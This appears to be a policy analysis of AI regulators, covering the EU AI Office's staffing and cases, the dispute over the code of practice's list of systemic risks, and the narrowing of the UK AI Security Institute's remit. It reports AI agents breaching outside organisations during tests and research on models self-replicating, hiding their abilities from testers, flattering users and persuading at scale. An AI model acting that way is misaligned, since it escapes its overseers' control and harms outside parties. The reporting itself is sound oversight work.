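*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026. The regulation and compliance team had 34 staff and the AI safety team had 38. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts for the new enforcement work, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the safety team had more than 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds,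 particularly in cybersecurity.

Neither the 34-person compliance team nor the 38-person safety team has present-day harms or catastrophic risk as its only mission. The safety team works on models with systemic risks, which include threats to fundamental rights and harmful manipulation as well as biological weapons and loss of control. The compliance team's name suggests that it works on the whole Act, which contains rules on models as well as on systems. Some work, such as checking that developers have a copyright policy, falls under neither mission. The published figures count people by team, so they cannot show how many hours staff spend on each mission.

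The safety team's recruitment may affect which risks it pursues. A team that specialises mainly in cybersecurity may find hacking easier to recognise and investigate than threats to fundamental rights, just as the US Forest Service's foresters favoured timber. There is no evidence yet that this has happened in Brussels.

The 38 proposed posts also leave the balance between the two missions unclear. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) describes them as a new team and reports that Brussels aimed to look for sexually explicit material, fake photos and videos, and cyber threats to public infrastructure. If that is right, the recruits will work on both missions, and how the Office divides their time will be one of the first signs of its priorities.

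The other four teams work on excellence in AI and robotics, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and AI in health and life science, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. The Office also supports a strategy to get more European businesses to use AI and a programme to develop new uses for generative AI in 14 industrial sectors. Promoting AI is therefore a third mission, and the two teams most concerned with enforcing the Act have only 72 of the 145 staff.

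Carrigan linked poor performance in US agencies to supporting and restraining the same targets, and the AI Office does both. It might help a European company develop a model and later have to investigate it. Its separate teams reduce that conflict, but they may share less information as a result. The conflict between protecting the public and promoting the industry may be larger than the competition between present-day harms and catastrophic risk.

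### Hiring and how many people the Office needs

The Office has struggled to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from about September 2025, reported that advertised salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000, while leading AI companies could pay technical staff more than a million dollars a year. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission faces political pressure to balance nationalities. Recruitment took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two employees had left for the UK's AI Security Institute.

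Senior posts also stayed empty. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until July 2026. In 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160, but seven months after that deadline it had 145.

Outside estimates of the staff the Office needs are much higher. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 people, almost three times as many as they had in July 2026. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Even if all 38 proposed posts went to the compliance and safety units, those units would have 110 people in total.

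Both estimates are older than the final Omnibus, which added to the Office's work. The law requires the Office to have adequate resources, but it gives no number and leaves the decision to the normal budget procedure. It also reserves no resources for either mission. If the extra money does not arrive, the Office will have to supervise more chatbots and platforms with its current staff, which could take time away from its work on frontier models.

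Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people at the Office worked on enforcement and that they should focus on the few developers of the most capable models. She suggested starting with risks such as cyberattacks, but warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible "warning shot". Focusing on these developers does not necessarily favour work on catastrophic risks over work on present-day harms, because they also sell some of the most widely used chatbots. But a small company that deceives its customers would receive less attention.

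### The postponed rules on high-risk systems

The strongest apparent evidence of crowding out is that the Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, while the Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on models, including frontier models, on 2 August 2026 as planned. The rules on systems such as tools for hiring, education and credit decisions were due to apply that same day. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027, so people who face biased hiring tools have to wait 16 months longer for those protections. It also moved the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

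For some of them, the loss will last longer than the postponement. The rules do not cover a system already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting the new requirements. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that exempt systems must still comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities.

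But a convincing case of crowding out also needs a connection between the two changes, and in the law, the legislators gave a different reason for the delay. The technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show compliance were late, and many member states were late in setting up enforcement authorities. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would greatly increase companies' costs. Most of the missing work belonged to standards organisations and national governments, so more staff for model supervision in Brussels would not explain the delay.

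Legislators do not always give their full reasons. The Omnibus belongs to a wider programme to simplify EU rules for business, and concern about costs appears throughout it. If another goal displaced the rules on high-risk systems, it was more likely reducing the burden on companies than preventing catastrophes. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that members approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

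The Commission may be partly responsible for the delay, because the Omnibus mentions late guidance as well as late standards, and guidance is partly the Commission's job. In its announcement of 31 July, two days before the original deadline, the Commission listed finished guidelines for model developers, but its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft. The Office might have put models first at the expense of other work, but the order of the Act's deadlines is a simpler explanation. The rules for model developers had applied since August 2025, so their guidelines were needed sooner. The Commission had also finished its guidelines on prohibited practices, which mostly concern present-day harms.

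### The ban on sexual deepfake tools

The law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules also added protection against present-day harms. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

The ban applies to providers of "nudification" apps, whose purpose is to make such images, and to providers of general systems, such as chatbots, that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack adequate safeguards. A developer can therefore keep selling a powerful image generator if it takes reasonable steps to prevent this use and corrects abuse that comes to light. Users break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material.

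The Omnibus suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse requests, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Developers use similar methods to stop chatbots from helping with weapons. Officials who learn to judge safeguards against deepfakes should find it easier to judge those against biological misuse, and vice versa, and this kind of shared work reduces competition between the missions.

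The AI Office will share enforcement of the ban with national authorities. The Office covers chatbots from model developers and AI inside very large platforms, while national authorities cover apps that small companies build on models made by others, which may include many nudification apps. The Office will probably handle fewer cases, but they will involve larger companies, including some that it also supervises for catastrophic risk.

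The Omnibus reduced the Office's work on present-day harms in some ways and expanded it in others. It delayed the rules on high-risk systems, but it added the deepfake ban and gave the Office more systems to supervise. It also widened the range of systems for which companies may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Whether the Office has enough staff for the added work is a separate question.

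### What the Office asked first

The Office's officials decide what to investigate, so its first formal actions are a better guide to its own choices than the dates, which legislators set. Before enforcement began, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the Office was expected to start with issues common to all model developers, such as safety and security.

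By late August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that a spokesman said the requests concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models. In The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described the subjects as mostly safety and copyright. He did not mention discrimination, deception or sexual deepfakes.

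The Commission did not name the companies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarised an interview in which Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because officials had already been in close contact with them. Not receiving a request could therefore mean that the Office was watching a developer more closely.

These requests suggest that the Office put security first. They are weaker evidence that present-day harms got less attention as a result, because the requests went to companies as developers of models, and the rules on high-risk systems and sexual deepfakes did not yet apply. Questions about "safety" could also have covered threats to fundamental rights, which the Act includes among systemic risks. The Commission has not published the questionnaires, which would show whether the questions did cover them.

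Some of the Office's time goes to copyright, which belongs to neither mission. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, even if its model poses no systemic risk. Compliance with these duties is easier to check than a developer's assessment of loss of control, so an agency under pressure to show results might favour enforcing them over both missions.

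### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

The Office's most important cases so far arose from incidents that developers disclosed just before its powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that, during security testing, an AI agent using two of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share models. At the end of the month Anthropic revealed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that were supposed to keep the models away from real systems.

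The Commission was already talking to both companies by 31 July, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October it sent them requests for information, seeking more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. The Commission had not legally opened an investigation, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the requests as one.

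Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. More than four months after the first disclosure, the Commission had neither opened proceedings nor imposed a fine.

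That pace is not unusual for the Commission. When its powers over very large platforms took effect in August 2023, it opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, according to Christoph. The team that enforced those rules was also larger and had experience of competition cases. Formal proceedings matter mainly as a step towards a fine, because the Commission can demand information, evaluate the models and require corrective measures without them.

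The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research. Both companies' models escaped during testing, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered such incidents at all. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some of the Act's duties do begin before release, which supports that view. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, but that duty does not establish what the developer must do to keep a test under control.

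Whether the research exemption covers incidents that occur before a model's release will affect the Office's work on catastrophic risk far more than its work on present-day harms. A biased hiring tool does harm when an employer uses it, and by then the exemption no longer protects the provider. A model that escapes its developer's control can do harm before the developer has offered it to anyone. If the exemption covers such escapes, the Office could have ample staff and a strong interest in preventing them and still be unable to punish a developer for one.

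Political pressure could also slow the cases. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google in July under a different law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the EU would pay "a very big price". Most leading model developers are American, and they also own many of the chatbots and platforms that the Office supervises. A Commission that feared retaliation might hesitate to fine them over a hacking incident or a deepfake, so this pressure could weaken both missions rather than favor one over the other.

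## Which risks developers must assess: the dispute over the EU code of practice

An agency can become less able to pursue one of its missions even if all its staff keep the same jobs. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The definition of "systemic risk" therefore determines what developers test for, what they report to the AI Office, and what the Office can fine them for ignoring. If the definition leaves out discrimination, the Office cannot penalise a developer for failing to assess it, even with twice the staff. In 2025, critics said an EU code of practice's drafters had narrowed the definition in this way.

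### What the code is and who wrote it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details how developers can meet the Act's rules on models, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The July 2025 final text of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* states that its drafters assumed about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules for such models.

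Independent experts, selected by the AI Office as chairs and vice-chairs, drafted the code. One was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also led the International AI Safety Report. The experts received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 responses to their first draft and 336 to their second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They also held workshops with developers and met representatives of national governments and the European Parliament.

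Developers can choose whether to sign the code. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, as AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. Developers that don't sign must show another way that they comply, and may face closer scrutiny, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

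Accounts differ on how much protection signing the code gives. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) wrote in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that companies following the code enjoy a "presumption of compliance". But according to the preamble to the third draft, following the code would not be "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and a gap in the code would not release a developer from its duty to assess systemic risks. The AI Office could therefore still find that a signatory had broken the Act, although it would be awkward to punish a company for following instructions that the Commission had published.

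### How the list of risks changed

The drafters published three versions of the code before the final one (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025). Each version listed risks that every signatory had to assess.

| Version | Risks every signatory had to assess | Position of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Compulsory |
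| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human oversight; harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four as in the third draft | Developers must consider it, but need a full assessment only if they find it systemic |

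In the first draft, which the European Commission published, the drafters asked readers how the code should treat two present-day harms, sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material. In the second draft, they moved automated AI research, previously a separate entry, under loss of human oversight.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, thought even the first draft had its priorities backwards. Its Brussels organisation, CDT Europe, described a form of crowding out that would happen inside companies rather than inside an agency. It argued that developers have limited capacity and will spend it on the risks the code names, so work on weapons or loss of control, where it saw little evidence of danger, could take resources from work on bias and privacy, where it saw plenty.

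Part of that argument is out of date. CDT Europe doubted that existing or imminent models added much to the risk of cyberattacks, but in 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations during tests. Its point about limited capacity still holds for small companies and open-source projects, which CDT Europe particularly had in mind. The point is less persuasive for the largest developers, which can afford to test for both kinds of risk.

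The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration", alongside privacy breaches and sexual deepfakes. Signatories had to assess a risk on this list only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. The drafters also required "risk tiers" only for the four compulsory risks. Each tier describes a level of danger, and at least one must mark a level the company would consider unacceptable. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark on Fundamental Rights* (2025) compared these tiers to red lines, which companies would no longer have to draw for discrimination.

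The final text partly reversed this. A signatory must now look for risks to fundamental rights in three steps:

1. It lists risks that could be systemic, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy breaches and sexual deepfakes.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
3. It decides which of them are systemic. To qualify, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model.

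If discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk, the developer must test for it, estimate its probability and severity, and hold back the model unless the risk is acceptable. If it does not qualify, the code requires no further work on it. Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation do not have to qualify, because the drafters had already decided that they were systemic. If discrimination does qualify, the main remaining difference from those four risks is that the developer can use another standard of acceptability if tiers do not suit it.

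WITNESS, a human rights organisation, had criticised the third draft of the code. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it called the final version "more balanced" but complained that the drafters had still put industry's interests ahead of stronger protection for rights.

### The drafters' reasons and their critics' replies

The drafters gave two main reasons for shortening the compulsory list. They wanted it to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which they considered the core of the Act's definition. They also called the removed risks serious but "better addressed" elsewhere, as the European Commission recorded in the third draft. They pointed to the Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest online "gatekeepers".

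There is also a practical case for this, because bias often depends on how a product is used and a developer cannot foresee every product other companies will build on its model.

Eight of the AI Act's negotiators objected within weeks. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) told the Commission that voluntary assessment of risks to rights was "never the intention". They accused the code's drafters of confusing how the Commission classifies a model as posing systemic risk, which depends largely on its capabilities, with which risks the developer must then assess. They said the developer must assess any systemic risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. They added that a code cannot narrow the essential rules of an EU law, because only legislators can settle those rules.

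A group including the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, made a similar case in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They responded to the claim that the draft made compliance easier by building on companies' existing safety policies. Many of those policies, including Meta's and Google's, left out bias and discrimination, so copying them would repeat the omission. The group also argued that the draft would shift responsibility from the few companies that train models to the many that buy them.

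CDT, whose European organisation signed that letter, said buyers are badly placed to take on this responsibility because the third draft required developers to document how they looked for bias in their training data, but not to share that information with companies building products with the model. CDT also argued that discrimination is related to advanced capabilities. It cited a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues of prejudice against African American English, a dialect associated with descendants of enslaved people in the United States. The study found that larger models could become more prejudiced against the dialect's speakers even as they got better at understanding it.

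### What the Act's definition supports

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces these passages.

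This wording supports the drafters on one important point, because it makes the capability condition part of the definition of the risk itself and not only of the test for classifying models. Benifei and colleagues began their quotation of the definition after that condition. Reach can help show that a risk has a significant impact, but the text does not make it a substitute for the link to capabilities. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act likewise opens by attributing systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities".

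Other passages support the critics. The definition names fundamental rights, so a risk to them can be systemic. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* (2024) gives "harmful bias and discrimination" as an example, and adds that systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Recitals help courts interpret the articles of an EU law but cannot override them. CDT also noted that developers must report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. It would be odd to require developers to report these breaches but not to assess the risk of them.

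The rules for classifying models create another difficulty for the drafters. The Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk category if its impact is equivalent to that of the most capable models, and one criterion is the number of users. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that apparently fell below the computing threshold. If the Commission designated R1 because many people used it, a strict capability test might exclude the harms that its popularity made serious.

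Much therefore depends on the meaning of "specific to". If it means that a risk exists only in the most advanced models, bias found in weaker models would never qualify, and assistance with cyberattacks would stop qualifying once ordinary models could provide it. If it means that advanced capabilities make a risk substantially worse, some kinds of discrimination would qualify. The second draft used the same definition and still required developers to assess discrimination, so the definition alone did not force the drafters to drop that requirement.

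Both sides overstated their case. The negotiators called the assessment of risks to rights "entirely voluntary", but the third draft required developers to take up foreseeable risks that met the capability condition. The drafters had no clear basis in the Act for treating a whole class of rights risks as optional. The final text follows the Act's definition more closely, because it requires developers to consider those risks before deciding whether they qualify. However, it leaves "specific to" undefined and states that the Act's definition prevails over any other interpretation. The EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision on what that definition means.

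### A chatbot that disadvantages dialect speakers

To see what depends on this reading, suppose a developer trains a frontier model that understands a regional dialect well but treats its speakers worse. Asked for career advice, the model suggests less skilled jobs to people who write in the dialect than to people who ask the same question in the standard language. A phone company buys access to the model and builds it into a general chatbot for its customers.

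A developer that has signed the EU code of practice must put discrimination on its initial list of risks. It then decides whether its model's prejudice is specific to high-impact capabilities. It could answer no because smaller models have similar prejudices, or yes because the prejudice gets worse as models grow. Either answer is defensible under the current wording, but if the developer answers no, the code requires nothing more, which saves it the cost of testing and correcting the model.

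The phone company's chatbot does not select job applicants, mark students or decide who gets credit, so the high-risk rules do not apply to it. The company must tell customers that they are talking to an AI, but it does not have to check whether the chatbot treats dialect speakers fairly.

If an employer instead used the same model in a tool that ranked applicants, the tool's provider would have to manage risks to fundamental rights once the postponed high-risk rules apply. CDT argued that even this duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by supplying technical information. A company that merely buys a model cannot retrain it. CDT may exaggerate this limit, though, since the provider could still test the tool on applications written in the dialect and choose another model if the rankings were unfair.

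The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to the personal data in customers' conversations. It requires an impact assessment when using personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, but a routine customer-service chatbot may not meet that threshold. It is less certain whether the law covers the underlying model. According to CDT, European data protection authorities decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and an anonymous model falls outside the GDPR. The law might require the developer to remove names and addresses from its training data without requiring it to check how the model responds to a dialect.

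The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from very large online platforms and search engines, so it would not cover the phone company's chatbot. If a very large social network used the same model, it would have to assess the risks. CDT cited an early review of such assessments, which found that platforms had focused on what their users did and paid less attention to the design of their own services. The Digital Markets Act would not help in either case because it does not require companies to assess risks to fundamental rights.

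The prejudice could therefore reach every customer without any of these laws requiring either company to test for it. The gap would remain even if the developer itself offered the chatbot. The AI Office would then supervise both the model and the product, but it would have no specific duty to enforce against this kind of bias.

Customers might still be able to sue under discrimination law. CDT Europe warned that it was unclear how that law applied to AI models and that it protects only certain characteristics, so a claimant might have to show that the dialect was closely tied to ethnic origin. Claimants would also need to know that the chatbot had treated them differently.

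### Crowding out or a division of labour

The code can reasonably leave some risks to other laws, and legislators can fill gaps later. The ban on sexual deepfake tools, for example, now covers a harm that the third draft had left on its optional list. But the dialect example shows that the drafters' assurance about other laws was too broad. When they moved discrimination off the compulsory list, no other law replaced the duty to assess it for ordinary chatbots.

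It is harder to show that concern about catastrophic risk caused the change. The third draft also relaxed duties that protect against catastrophes. It ended a fixed six-month cycle for re-evaluating models and required developers to publish safety documents only where this was necessary to assess or reduce risk. This suggests a wider effort to reduce the burden on companies. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues reported that a participant at a drafting workshop in March 2025 spoke of reducing requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. The researchers blamed corporate pressure, not worry about weapons or loss of control.

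The final text is also evidence against a direct trade-off between the two missions. The drafters restored the duty to consider rights without removing any of the four compulsory risks, which the critics had not asked them to drop. But the missions did not end up with equal legal force. Every developer must assess the risks of weapons and loss of control, while each decides for itself whether discrimination is a risk it must assess.

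Splitting the AI Office would not correct this, because a separate rights regulator would have to apply the same definition. The Office could do more by explaining what "specific to" means. It can already ask signatories for records of the key decisions in their risk assessments, which would show how often they considered discrimination and ruled it out. In the code's second draft, the Office suggested that parts of the risk list might fit better in its own guidelines, since the definition must apply equally to companies that do not sign. The code's chairs have urged the Commission to take the narrower view and to state in its enforcement priorities that developers' duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

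## Safety institutes whose remits were narrowed

Ministers can end the competition between two missions by removing one from an agency's remit. The British government did this to its AI Safety Institute with a press release and a letter. The institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and had no statute of its own, so the minister in charge could change what it worked on without a vote in Parliament. The US Commerce Department made a similar change to its own institute four months later.

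### The British institute's first remit

The UK's AI Safety Institute opened on 2 November 2023, at the end of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised that the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The institute grew out of the four-month-old Frontier AI Taskforce and kept the taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth.

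In a founding paper that month, the UK government set out four areas for the first evaluations: dangerous uses such as weapons and cybercrime, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts included biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, psychological effects and damage to democracy. Officials expected to do some of this testing after a model's release, using incident reports and usage data. They also suggested the institute might develop ways to check training data for bias and help set up a process for the public to report harms.

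The institute's founding paper set out these plans tentatively, describing what early evaluations would "likely" cover and leaving the institute free to adjust its activities. Earlier, in its introduction to the Bletchley summit, the UK government had written that misinformation, bias and discrimination were best addressed by existing international processes and each country's domestic policies, which suggested that ministers saw bias as a matter for other bodies. But the introduction described the scope of a conference, and the institute's founding paper was broader.

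### The change of name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Labour government's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release Kyle said that its work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute had not been focusing on bias before. His department soon took that position, and a spokesperson quoted in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* said bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities".

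Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wanted the institute to concentrate on the most serious risks, and he thought the new name matched what the public expected of it. In a milder written statement on the AI Security Institute, published the same day, he described the staff's work as not centred on freedom of speech, "or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

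That last phrase hints at a better argument than the ones Kyle made openly. A technical body that tests for bias has to choose between conflicting definitions of fairness. This draws it into a political dispute, and it could lose support from one party or the other. Testing whether a model helps people make nerve agents carries much less of that risk.

Kyle kept some present-day harms, such as fraud and child sexual abuse, in the institute's remit, and he created a criminal misuse team to work on such crimes with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The remit therefore still covered crime but no longer covered unfairness. For example, the institute would still be concerned with a pensioner robbed by someone using a cloned voice, but not with a job applicant rejected by a biased model, even though the discrimination might be unlawful.

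The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from about May 2025, describes one method of studying crime. Researchers and government partners wrote requests for technical help, such as how to embezzle money without alerting auditors. They reworded these into a much larger set and gave them to various models. Another language model then sorted the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. A high proportion of substantial answers would suggest weak safeguards.

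The institute acknowledged that these tests used only text and single questions, and that they measured whether a model would comply, not how much its answer would help a criminal. It planned to compare people using AI with people using only internet search. Child abuse material had been a headline subject in February, but the agenda called it an "emerging area" that the institute was still exploring. In July 2025 the institute was hiring for the criminal misuse work, according to the AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*

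Some early coverage overstated the change. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the institute no longer appeared to be looking at the possibility of AI running out of control. Kyle kept that subject in his letter, citing a warning in the International AI Safety Report that risks might come from models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Under the May agenda, a dedicated team was studying whether models could copy themselves across the internet or hide their abilities from testers. The minister had removed subjects from the institute's work on present-day harms but not from its work on catastrophic risks.

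### Where the work on bias was supposed to go

In his letter, Kyle named the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the government's work on AI assurance, both in his own department, as other places for addressing the dropped subjects.

The Challenge was a grant programme that ran from 2023 to March 2025 and gave just over £465,000 to four projects, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). Officials had known it would end soon. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's database of public contracts, lists a £37,040 award to King's College London for its part in the Challenge, made on 1 January 2025 and running to 31 March. About five weeks before the programme ended, Kyle cited it as a place where his department was dealing with bias.

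It produced some good research. One team gave language models sets of CVs that differed only in the applicants' names and asked them to rank the candidates, 200 times for each of four jobs. The models showed racial and gender bias, but its direction depended on the job. For a human resources post, one model favoured black candidates and tended to prefer women, while for a senior software post it favoured Asian candidates and tended to prefer men. Researchers at King's College London found that a model hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest did worse for patients with short medical records, including emergency admissions. The Open University found varying levels of gender and disability bias in a system that predicts how the university's students will do.

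DSIT concluded that all four projects had detected some bias, which slightly overstates the result of the fourth. In that project, the Alan Turing Institute studied a model that classifies the mood of financial news. The team found no significant gap between texts about richer and poorer parts of the world, though the model performed inconsistently on real news.

The Challenge could not have replaced the institute's work on bias even if it had continued. Three of the four teams studied specialised systems, which an institute devoted to the most advanced models would probably never have tested. Only the CV project tested general-purpose language models, and its researchers did not have the early access that developers give the institute, so no team in the programme could look for bias in a frontier model before its release.

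In a later written answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government referred to the Challenge in the past tense. The Challenge had helped the equality and data protection regulators develop their own guidance, so some of its value may last. The government also presented the AI Security Institute's tests of safeguards as complementing this work on bias, which is odd because ministers had told the institute not to focus on bias.

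The assurance work continued. AI assurance means the services, such as audits and technical tests, that companies use to check that a system works as it should. In May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, named a wider assurance sector as one of three ways the government was making AI development responsible, according to Westminster Brief. Assurance is also partly an industrial policy, since ministers want Britain to lead the market for it. An auditor may well look for bias, but British businesses have no general duty to hire one, and a rejected applicant can't ask the assurance industry to open a case.

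### "From the start"

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" by the change. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said the government had promised to tackle a range of harms through the safety institute, and it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the decision a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He argued that if the government stopped looking at the data used to train models, it would leave decisions about that data to the largest internet platforms.

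AI Now, an American research organisation, objected to the institute's closer partnership with the Ministry of Defence, arguing that security weaknesses in frontier models make military use risky. This objection is to the direction of the institute's expansion, so restoring its work on bias would not address it.

Hogarth replied in the government's press release that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security". Readers can check this claim against the plans set out in the institute's founding paper and later research agenda.

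| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Research agenda, about May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and dangerous science | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Other crime, such as fraud | Little detail | A separate research area |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Yes |
| Psychological effects | Yes | Yes, including emotional attachment to chatbots |
| Effects of widespread use on the economy and public services | Little detail | A separate research area |
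| Privacy | Yes | Not a separate research area |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Not a research area |

The 2023 plans do not support Hogarth's account, since one of the four priorities included bias. Some of the institute's early work does not support it either. Meyer pointed out that the institute had invited grant applications on societal risks and had considered the possibility that AI would reinforce bias in transport or emergency services. The department's statement that bias had "never" been a priority is hard to reconcile with the government's founding paper.

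Hogarth has a stronger case on where most of the testing effort went. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Research*, a web page from before the renaming, describes evaluations of cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities and safeguards. It also mentions research on "societal resilience", but not bias. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its biological, cyber and software development abilities and its safeguards, but reported no test of discrimination.

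The AI Security Institute's work fit the word "security" less well after the renaming than before it. Its May 2025 agenda includes studies of whether people form one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and whether AI advice about health, relationships or careers leaves them better or worse off. In July 2025 the institute said it had set up a societal resilience team in response to problems such as chatbots influencing young people toward self-harm and AI tools undermining learning in schools. These are present-day harms, and many of them are not crimes.

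Persuasion became one of the AI Security Institute's most prominent subjects. In December 2025 the institute published a study of it in *Science*, in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In April 2026 the institute reported that how users phrase their prompts affects how readily a model tells them what they want to hear (sycophancy). In May it agreed to work with Microsoft on societal resilience as well as high-risk capabilities.

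Research on persuasion belongs to both missions. A chatbot that flatters a lonely user may harm that person today, while one that can manipulate people on a large scale could sway an election or persuade an AI company's staff to give it more freedom. The institute treats human-like deception as a possible step towards loss of control, so it could defend this research as security work, which would be difficult to do for research on biased hiring. Hogarth's reply fairly describes the main testing programme, but the institute has never worked only on security, and ministers dropped bias while letting other societal research grow.

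### The American institute

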